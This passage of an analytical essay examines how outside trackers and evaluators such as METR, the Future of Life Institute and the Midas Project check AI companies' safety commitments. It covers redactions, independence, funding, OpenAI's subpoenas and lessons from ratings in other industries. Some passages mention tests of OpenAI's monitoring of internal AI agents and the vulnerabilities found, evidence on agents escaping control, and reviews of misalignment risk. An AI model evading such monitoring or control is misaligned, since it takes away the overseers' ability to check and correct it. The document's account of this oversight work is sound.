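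Anthropic's control over the text has varied between reviews. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, also without pay, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary, which appeared in its system card. A month and a half later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether.

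| Subject of METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mainly Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus ten working days of access for METR's own tests | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Redact or veto | No redactions; minor changes that left the conclusions alone |
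| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

In these three cases, Anthropic withheld the most from the public where METR had seen the most. But deep access does not always lead to heavy redaction. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about whether AI agents could escape their control. According to METR's own posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

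The subject probably explains the difference. Evidence about whether agents might misbehave is embarrassing but would not help a rival much, while evidence about how quickly a company's training methods are improving, and what limits them, could help a rival a great deal.

### Reasons for keeping outsiders out

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. It announced that METR would have "employee-like access", which meant company equipment, a workspace and internal tools for six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access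 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The security concern is reasonable because every organisation that holds a company's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

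Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to assess, because the same redaction can protect both the public and the company's profits. If rivals learned how Anthropic speeds up its research, they might build dangerous models sooner, and they might also take its customers. Outsiders who can't read the redacted passage can't tell which concern mattered more.

In late 2026, a British parliamentary committee asked for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

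The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He conceded that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that a committee could still see it in confidence. Byrne's argument is stronger. The danger of helping rivals is a reason to limit who reads the report and how they store it, and White doesn't explain in the letter why a committee could not read it under those conditions. Anthropic could still argue that committees leak.

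All this access depends on the companies' continued consent. Armed groups that sign Geneva Call's deed accept inspections in advance, whereas an AI company can decide each time whether to grant access and how much. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A month later, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but a company that chooses its examiners can avoid the ones it expects to be hardest on it.

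### Proposals for regular audits

Several groups want companies to give outsiders inside access routinely. In 2025 Homewood and colleagues proposed that companies hire outsiders to review whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who conducts the review, what the reviewers may see and how much they disclose. They acknowledge drawbacks, including the risk that confidential information leaks or that a bad result damages the company's reputation. Their proposal most directly addresses disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a reviewer could ask how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

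In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader system in which auditors would verify companies' safety and security claims and also judge their practices against outside standards. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

Deception is a serious problem for any reviewer who depends on the company for data. METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. For that review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so the evaluators could see what the public would not see. But METR later conceded that its practices would not withstand a developer that set out to game the review. If Anthropic had shown METR false figures in 2026, interviews with 15 employees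 might or might not have exposed them.

An evaluator can reduce this dependence by testing the company's safeguards directly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks in 2026 testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also concerned this kind of internal monitoring, but here outsiders tested it themselves instead of relying on a sentence in a system card.

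Companies have begun to promise audits too. Anthropic reports that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment whose signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarises the pledge, a company could comply by engaging an evaluator and showing it very little, so trackers should record whether the company engaged an evaluator, what the evaluator saw and what it could publish.

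Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR's November assessment does poorly on repeatability because a second team could not redo the analysis from the public version. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. A subpoena would not require the company's consent, but legislators would still need someone to interpret the documents.

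### Access against freedom to publish

A tracker working from public documents can publish everything it knows, but it may detect only a small share of breaches. An evaluator inside the company can detect far more but may have to withhold some of the evidence. For promises that only insiders can observe, an inside evaluator is usually better for the public, because an outside tracker can't report breaches it has no way to see. In the case of the August risk report, for example, METR could not publish all its evidence, but it could tell readers that Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than its public one.

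The terms of access matter, though. Redaction removes evidence, but readers can still tell how much they are taking on trust if the evaluator writes the conclusions and may disclose how much is missing. A company's right to edit the text is more worrying, because readers can't tell which sentences it changed. METR approved the final text on Mythos 5.1, which is some protection but doesn't show what the first draft contained.

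A company with a veto over publication would mostly use it to block bad reviews, so a favourable review that appears can still be good evidence, as long as the evaluator did not soften it to get it published. But when no review appears, outsiders cannot tell whether no review took place or the company suppressed it. Trackers can partly address this by asking companies to announce each outside review when it begins, with its scope and the company's rights over the text. Readers would then notice if a review never came out or if the company had dropped a planned check.

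## Do trackers have the expertise, money and independence they need?

METR could spend eleven weeks examining Anthropic because it had researchers who understood the data and enough donated money to work without a fee. Most trackers have neither. One person writes AI Lab Watch, and the Midas Project, which has accused Google, OpenAI and xAI of breaking their commitments, had one employee in October 2025. What such small teams can check depends on how much technical knowledge each commitment requires.

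### Careful reading and specialist judgement

Much of what trackers have established so far took more patience than training. Anyone who can read a table can see that a score of 71.9% is above xAI's limit of 50%. Comparing two versions of a policy, or a model's release date with the date of its system card, is similar work. A dispute over wording, such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, requires some of the close reading that lawyers do, but a careful amateur can still set out the competing interpretations.

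Judging whether a company's safety tests were good enough is much harder. Suppose a system card reports that a model gives little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. To assess that, a reader needs to know which steps defeat most people who try, because a model can do well on textbook questions and still be of little use at a laboratory bench. The reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which is known as elicitation. The Future of Life Institute has one indicator for elicitation and another for uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm. Weak elicitation, or a trial with too few participants to detect an effect, can make a dangerous model look safe.

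Tests of hacking ability raise the same problem, because the results depend on how closely the target resembles a well-defended network and on what tools the testers gave the model. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a lay reader could find the missing safeguards by comparing two documents, but could not easily assess OpenAI's excuse that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because outside tests gave conflicting evidence.

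A tracker without specialists can still record whether a company described its method and who reviewed it, as long as it presents the result as a measure of disclosure. It can also leave a subject out. For example, the institute does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough for it to distinguish between them.

### How trackers find the skills

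A lone author can apply one standard throughout and publish within days, but nobody else catches the mistakes, and the project stops when its author does. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch has not been updated since September 2025. When the Future of Life Institute reused his list of safety research in 2026, its staff had to update the list and add companies he had never covered, and AI Lab Watch does not include those changes.

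The university researchers who scored the White House commitments could check one another's work, and they mostly avoided technical judgements by scoring companies on what they had disclosed. But an academic paper is a one-time assessment, and nobody has a duty to repeat this one, so its scores still describe the end of 2024.

The institute relies on its grading panel for expertise. Five of the seven panellists are university researchers in machine learning or AI safety. The others are Robert Trager, who studies international governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode. None of the panellists' biographies in the index mentions a background in biology or computer security, although judging tests for dangerous capabilities draws on both. The institute concedes that its panel cannot cover every relevant field. It fills some of the gaps with help from other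 organisations, including SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported the research on whistleblowing policies, and several of the safety scores come from benchmarks run at Stanford and the Center for AI Safety.

METR employs people who can run technical tests, but they are expensive. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, calls hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on its work, and attributes part of the difficulty to "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. Any tracker that wants to assess whether a cybersecurity evaluation was adequate has to recruit from much the same pool as the company that ran it.

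### Keeping up with releases

For the July 2026 edition of the index, the institute chose its companies using a leaderboard from 11 April, emailed its survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. That timetable is reasonable for seven busy experts, but in September the index still contained nothing about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. The Midas Project covers far less, but it can respond faster because it picks one release and one promise at a time.

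Software can do some of the reading. In its first months the Midas Project built a site that monitors changes in AI companies' safety policies. A language model can search a long system card, list every promise in a framework, or find passages where two documents seem to conflict. Somebody still has to check what it finds, as Wang and colleagues did with their AI search tool, because a complaint can depend on a short qualifier such as "where appropriate and practicable". Current models can probably also point out flaws in the design of a biology test, but a tracker without a biologist has to accept the criticism without being able to check it.

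The best AI tools come from the companies under examination, which creates an unusual conflict of interest. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to help analyse a set of legal demands from OpenAI, because he thought this was fairest to the company. A tracker that ranks nine companies can't assess each one with its own model and still treat them alike. It could instead put the same question to models from several companies and have a person settle the differences.

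### Budgets and donors

Tyler Johnston started the Midas Project's work in the summer of 2024 with less than $25,000 and some volunteers. Later that year, he reported on a fundraising page that it had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly another year. The largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He was asking for $119,000 more, and thought even $30,000 would pay for a second full-time employee. A year later he was still the only employee, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). Johnston told Field that the organisation had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

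On this budget, the Midas Project could not pay a team to repeat a company's biology tests, which is probably part of why it relies on comparing public documents.

METR is much larger. Its profile in Impala's nonprofit directory, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, lists 2025 revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million. That revenue is more than 180 times what the Midas Project received in 2024. According to the profile, no single source provided half or more of METR's revenue.

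METR's money comes from donations, and it has apparently become stricter about whose it will take. Barnes described a policy of accepting gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of the total. On a donation page that mentions its 2026 risk report, METR now refuses any gift from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It still accepts free use of the companies' models. METR's *Why donate?* presents independent funding as part of how it keeps its research accurate.

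The Future of Life Institute has received much larger gifts. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015, and in 2021 the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin donated tokens that it sold for about $665 million. With that much money, it does not need to please Musk or sell services to the companies it grades.

### Money from companies, money from a cause

A tracker can lose its independence by taking a company's money or by having a cause to advance, and avoiding both is difficult. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress, says on its *Support us* page that it does not lobby or advocate any position on AI policy. The same page lists paid work for xAI in 2025 and for Anthropic in 2024. The Midas Project takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or gifts from their leaders, but it openly campaigns.

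METR does not campaign in that way or charge companies for its reviews, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not meaningfully independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the firm being audited would generally have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

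Gyges was responding to a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The objection to that comparison is sound, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But the conclusion that METR is no check at all goes too far. METR disclosed that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was less reassuring than the published one, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. Friendships are more likely to affect how METR phrases an overall judgement, or which questions it asks, than whether it reports a discrepancy in the figures. METR has a written policy on conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports those it cannot remove. Some are unavoidable, because the people best able to evaluate advanced AI often know the people who build it.

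Indirect funding is harder for readers to see. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. There is reason to ask whether the same is true of trackers. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The Midas Project's rule covers companies and their leaders, so a grant from a fund financed by an investor does not break it.

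None of this makes the Midas Project's comparison of an OpenAI framework with an OpenAI system card less accurate, because readers can repeat it. Donors could have more influence over which companies a tracker examines. If a tracker never accuses a company whose investors fund the tracker, readers can't tell from its published work whether the company behaves well or the tracker hasn't looked. A public log of the releases it checked, including those where it found nothing wrong, would help readers tell the difference.

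### Can a campaigner grade fairly?

Nonprofits faced doubts about their credibility long before anyone graded AI companies. *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs* (Gourevitch, Lake and Stein, 2012) treats credibility as something nonprofits have to earn, because their audiences can rarely check what they report. People readily believe an organisation whose values they share. To persuade anyone else, it needs things such as independence from those with a stake in the result, openness about its methods, and outsiders who can check its work. It also gains credibility by criticising its own funders, as the Landmine Monitor has done.

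Trackers need to convince both readers who already fear advanced AI and those who don't. The first group will tend to accept a bad grade, but a company's lawyers, or a legislator who finds the fear exaggerated, will look for a motive. They can easily find one for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Several of the companies it grades are trying to build superintelligence, and low grades support the institute's case that companies cannot regulate themselves. Its staff also choose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

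The institute's best-known defence is that outsiders do the grading. This helps because people such as Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, have academic reputations to protect. But the institute chose them, and several share its concerns. David Krueger, for instance, started a well-known public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

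Revanur's position is more awkward. The institute says it chose panellists partly because they had no conflicts of interest. Yet her organisation, Encode, had backed some of Musk's legal arguments against OpenAI and received a subpoena from the company in August 2025. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had also publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework. Revanur's judgement may have been fair, and OpenAI still came second of nine, but she should not have graded the company unless the index disclosed the dispute beside her name. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether hers were unusual.

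Published evidence is a better answer, because a sceptic can use the grading sheets to regrade the companies without the parts that reflect the institute's own priorities. The indicator on superintelligence counts for about a sixtieth of the total if reviewers weigh indicators evenly. Existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's campaign, counts for a sixth. Removing that domain would raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.9 and leave the order of the companies unchanged, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart. The institute's views may therefore make the grades harsher, but they do little to explain the ranking.

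Musk's old gift does not seem to have helped his company either. In the July 2026 edition, xAI fell from a D to an F and from fourth place to seventh. The F is good evidence that the institute does not favour Musk, but it does not show whether the institute is too hard on the whole industry. That is the more serious charge, because the institute wants the industry to stop. Readers who distrust the institute have more reason to accept its ranking than its judgement that the best company deserves only a C+.

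### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also investigate the people who monitor them. In 2025 Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become a competitor, was suing to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. Field counted at least seven recipients by October, including the Midas Project, Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had received one personally in August.

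*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Calvin in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him. A sheriff's deputy delivered them while Calvin was having dinner at home. On 19 August a process server knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston was in California, and he received two 15-page subpoenas by email.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests to Encode. They covered documents and messages about:

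- any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and any money from him;
- contacts with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute concerning OpenAI;
- all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates;
- OpenAI's governance and any change to it;
- SB 53, then still a bill that Encode was supporting, and its possible effect on OpenAI;
- any coordination with Musk on an open letter to OpenAI;
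- bids to buy OpenAI, including Musk's.

The subpoena to The Midas Project did not mention SB 53, but it requested the names of every funder and all documents on OpenAI's governance and restructuring. Johnston said complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring.

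Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor, because it had filed a brief in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding. The Midas Project, which he described as "suddenly newly formed", had campaigned against the same restructuring. He defended the demand for "all" documents on SB 53 by saying that lawyers start with broad language and narrow it by negotiation. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said more broadly that the groups' backers might hold stakes in rival companies.

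Calvin and Johnston both said that OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Johnston also denied taking Musk's money, and pointed out that the Midas Project was 19 months old. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that Johnston had even said Musk ran xAI badly enough to make OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". OpenAI was also suspicious of a nonprofit called CANI, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, but the couple behind that company had named it after the street's former name.

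OpenAI's requests went well beyond its fair question about Musk's funding. He had funded the Future of Life Institute, and even thezvi, who is scathing about the rest of the requests, did not object to asking Encode about contributions from him. Negotiation might have reduced the number of documents on SB 53, but it does not explain why a lawsuit about OpenAI's corporate structure required any. The Midas Project had taken no part in the lawsuit, and a single question about Musk would have been enough. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal costs. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He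 also thought that Musk really was out to get OpenAI.

In August, a judge wrote of reconsidering an earlier decision after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. A magistrate judge then blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from gathering more evidence about Musk's bid and Meta's role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Encode formally objected to sharing its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. By October, Kwon was saying that evidence-gathering had ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. OpenAI completed its restructuring that month.

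The nonprofits kept most of their documents, but the subpoenas still harmed them. Encode had three full-time staff and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston looked for legal insurance after the subpoenas arrived, but every insurer he asked turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Some funders had told him before the subpoenas that his adversarial work carried too much legal risk for them, and the subpoenas supported that concern.

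A tracker's sources have the most to lose from a demand like this. The Midas Project had helped compile *The OpenAI Files*, a report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Few employees will tell a tracker about a skipped safety test if the company might later obtain the tracker's messages. Trackers can reduce that danger by keeping as few identifying records as possible and arranging legal help before they need it, perhaps through a shared fund.

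Trackers could also answer the reasonable part of OpenAI's question without waiting for a subpoena. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial and governance ties to their outside evaluators, and about the evaluators' commercial dependence on them. Trackers could publish the same information about themselves, naming their large donors and those donors' stakes in AI companies. Small donors could stay anonymous, since readers would learn little from their names and publishing them might expose the donors to future subpoenas.

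## Does being scored change what companies do?

A careful, independent tracker does little good if the companies it grades ignore it. It is hard to tell whether grades change what companies do, because a company that improves after a bad grade may have already planned the change or may be preparing for a new law. Other industries offer better evidence than AI, since nonprofits and rating agencies have been scoring companies on pollution, deforestation and animal welfare for longer.

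### Who has to react

A low grade carries no penalty of its own, but it matters if people the company depends on respond to it, or if managers expect them to.

| Who might react | What would show that the score mattered |
|---|---|
| Customers | Sales or contracts shift after a grade comes out, compared with similar companies whose grades did not change |
| Recruits and staff | Candidates turn down offers, or employees cite the grade in petitions and resignations |
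| Investors | Shareholders file resolutions or sell shares because of the grade |
| Lawmakers | Bills, hearings or letters use the tracker's findings |
| Rival companies | Low-ranked companies copy the practices that earned others their marks |

Survey answers are weak evidence for any of these. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of research on animal welfare campaigns, cites a survey of customers of a large American grocery chain in which 46% said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the store broke a promise to sell only cage-free eggs. But another study classified 55% of consumers as unwilling to pay anything extra for such eggs. Likewise, people who dislike an AI company breaking a promise may keep using its chatbot.

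In AI, the clearest reactions have come from lawmakers. British parliamentarians took up PauseAI's complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro in a letter, and a parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Each case concerned a specific finding about one company. Comparable evidence that customers, recruits or investors have reacted is hard to find.

### Ratings that firms did not ask for

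*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), the best-known study on the subject, covers several hundred firms that an independent agency had rated on their environmental record for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. It uses the agency's decision to rate many more firms. The newly rated firms had not volunteered, so the comparison was less likely to be distorted by firms that sought a rating because they were about to improve.

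Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015) summarizes research in which firms with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none. Such cuts are stronger evidence of changed behavior than a new policy would be, because the ratings were meant to reduce emissions. Chatterji and Toffel also argued that firms should respond most when improvement is cheap or the benefits are large. By that reasoning, a tracker should find it much easier to get an AI company to publish a missing document than to delay a profitable model.

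Ratings may also affect unrated companies. In *Can ratings have indirect effects?*, Sharkey and Bromley examined how firms responded when more of their peers received environmental ratings. Emissions often fell, although this varied with a firm's own rating, its competitors and the regulations it faced. If the same happens in AI, the AI Safety Index could influence companies it doesn't grade, and comparing graded with ungraded companies would understate its effect.

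A good rating can lead a company to do less of what earned it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes firms that gave less to charity after a rating identified them as generous. These firms had given more than others for many years, so the drop was not just a return to normal after one unusual year. The researchers suspect that managers wanted to avoid extra scrutiny and feared that generosity would look like neglect of shareholders. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise firms with favourable ratings, though they were slower to react. An AI company that ranks first for safety might worry that investors will expect it to release products late, but this is speculation.

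### Climate and forest pledges

Since 2022 the NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch, two nonprofits, have graded large companies on whether their climate pledges are clear and credible. As with AI safety frameworks, each company writes its own pledge and chooses how to measure it. NewClimate Institute's *Slow improvement in companies’ climate targets threatened by potential new offsetting loophole* (2024) found that 51 companies had pledged to cut emissions by an average of 30% by 2030, less than the 43% needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. The targets had improved slightly, but many relied on loopholes.

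The next edition, NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025), examined 20 companies in depth and rated none of their strategies as having "reasonable" or "high" integrity. Five of the 20 (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) also signed the White House AI commitments. According to the report, outdated accounting and fast-growing demand for electricity had made these companies' emissions targets less meaningful. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025) concluded that governments need to regulate companies' climate action better.

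The project's organisers claim some influence. In NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026), they recall that companies sometimes dismissed the findings in public while their sustainability staff discussed them constructively in private. A former sustainability chief at a European train operator, which the project had never graded, told them that he had used their recommendations to persuade his managers to change how they bought renewable electricity. This is a single anecdote, reported by the tracker itself.

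Forest 500, a ranking by the British nonprofit Global Canopy, has a longer record. Since 2014, it has assessed companies with the most influence on deforestation. Global Canopy's *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action on deforestation* (2026) reports that 168 of the 500 companies in the latest edition had no deforestation commitment for any of the products they trade, and 24 had not published one in twelve years of assessments. Only 19 companies had both strong commitments and significantly better implementation than most.

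Law seems to have prompted some of the other companies to act. An EU regulation due to apply from the end of 2026 will require companies to show that the beef, cocoa, timber and other goods they trade with the EU did not come from newly cleared land. Forty-five companies named the law as a reason for work on tracing their supplies in 2025. Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* (2026) puts the fines at 4% or more of a company's EU turnover. However, uncertainty about the law also seems to have discouraged companies from setting up checks, according to experts cited in Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026).

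These statements probably understate the ranking's effect, since a company can easily tell shareholders that it is preparing for a law but gains little by admitting that campaigners embarrassed it. Even so, 24 companies were scored for twelve years without publishing even a promise.

### Counting cage-free eggs

Some food companies have pledged that all their eggs will be cage-free by a certain year. Campaign groups check this using company reports, independent audits or confirmation from suppliers that they sell the company cage-free eggs. Asking the supplier is verification in the strict sense.

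By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due in 2024 or earlier (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). But more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, were due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics. The rate for the 2025 pledges alone must be lower, because the 64% includes the older pledges, which companies had mostly kept. Kroger, a major American grocery chain, was among the companies that missed the deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

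A commenter on the forum post *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* pointed out that the 92% figure counts companies instead of hens, so it would overstate progress if the companies that kept their commitments bought fewer eggs than those that did not.

Campaigners can also show where a global promise has failed, because anyone can count eggs by region. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release, compares companies' own figures. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels met its pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever reported 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023. It has announced that it will end its global pledge.

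Cage-free pledges seem to have helped hens. Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years that linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living outside cages, after accounting for the effect of laws. At that rate, a hundred pledges would correspond to a rise of 3.5 points. In the United States, the share rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%, though ten states also restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens over roughly the same period.

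The trackers' own contribution is harder to determine because the groups that track companies' egg commitments also organise protests and negotiate with companies. Faunalytics acknowledges that showing cause and effect would require a shared database of which companies campaigners had targeted, when, and with what tactics.

### What a number and a date add

Promises that a tracker can settle with one fact seem to fare better than those that need several judgements.

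| Promise | What a tracker has to establish | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs by 2025 or earlier | One percentage | 64% of pledges fulfilled |
| Better Chicken Commitment by 2025 or earlier | Five separate requirements | 6% of pledges fulfilled |
| An end to deforestation in supply chains | Commitments and practice for up to nine products | 4% of companies rated as leaders |
| Credible climate strategies | Whether targets, accounting and plans fit together | None of 20 companies rated "reasonable" or better |
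| A safety framework by the Paris AI summit | Whether a document exists | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories published one, some of them late |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The two animal welfare pledges are the fairest comparison because many of the same campaigners monitor both. The Better Chicken Commitment covers chickens raised for meat and requires more space, better housing, more humane slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside checks. Estimates in Faunalytics put the extra cost at 6% to 22%, compared with at least 8% to 19% for cage-free eggs, so cost alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The chicken pledge is newer, and producers particularly resist changing breeds. A company can also make progress on four of the requirements without fulfilling the pledge. About 76% of the companies with a chicken pledge due by 2025 have not publicly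 reported their progress.

When a commitment includes a number and a date, managers know what to order from their suppliers and outsiders know when to ask whether the company has met it. A company that promises to cut its emissions can change which emissions it counts, but a promise to use cage-free eggs leaves little room for redefinition. The NewClimate Institute therefore wants companies to add targets that outsiders can count, such as electric vehicles' share of a carmaker's sales. An AI company could similarly promise to publish a system card on the day it releases a model, which would have prevented most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

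Selection may explain part of the difference, because companies are more willing to set numerical targets they already expect to meet. A company that has missed one deadline may also avoid setting another. In April 2026 the hotel group Radisson wrote that it would focus on implementation "rather than setting additional time-bound public targets" where it saw no clear way to meet them.

### The AI companies' response

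The AI Safety Index has come out four times since late 2024, and the simplest measure of its influence is how many companies answer its survey. Five of eight did in December 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) writes that five companies took part "for the first time". This must mean that five was a new high, since xAI had answered earlier surveys. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously and that Meta was the only American company still refusing to answer the survey.

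Meta answered the next survey, in 2026, but xAI did not. Participation, which had risen until late 2025, stayed at five companies, while the number graded rose to nine with the addition of Mistral. Meta's change of mind may be the clearest sign that the index has some influence, because no law requires a company to fill in a nonprofit's questionnaire. But answering takes little effort, and the index gives credit for it.

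The grades show no general improvement. Among the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, Meta's grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may have lowered some of the grades.

Companies have sometimes published more after criticism. Google released its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after critical press coverage, though it may have planned to do so anyway, and it named an outside tester after the parliamentarians' letter. OpenAI said it would rewrite the disputed clause after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Both companies' responses concerned documents, and there is no evidence that either company changed its testing.

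In at least one case, outsiders more clearly led a company to change a safeguard. OpenAI says it repaired weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in its monitoring of AI agents. But those researchers tested the system with OpenAI's cooperation and did not grade it.

Changes that AI companies credit to a tracker are hard to find. Tegmark gave Kulp the example of Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy, but that was the scorer's opinion, not Google's. California had also just passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and could also explain the change. As with the forest ranking, the lack of public credit is only weak evidence that trackers have no effect.

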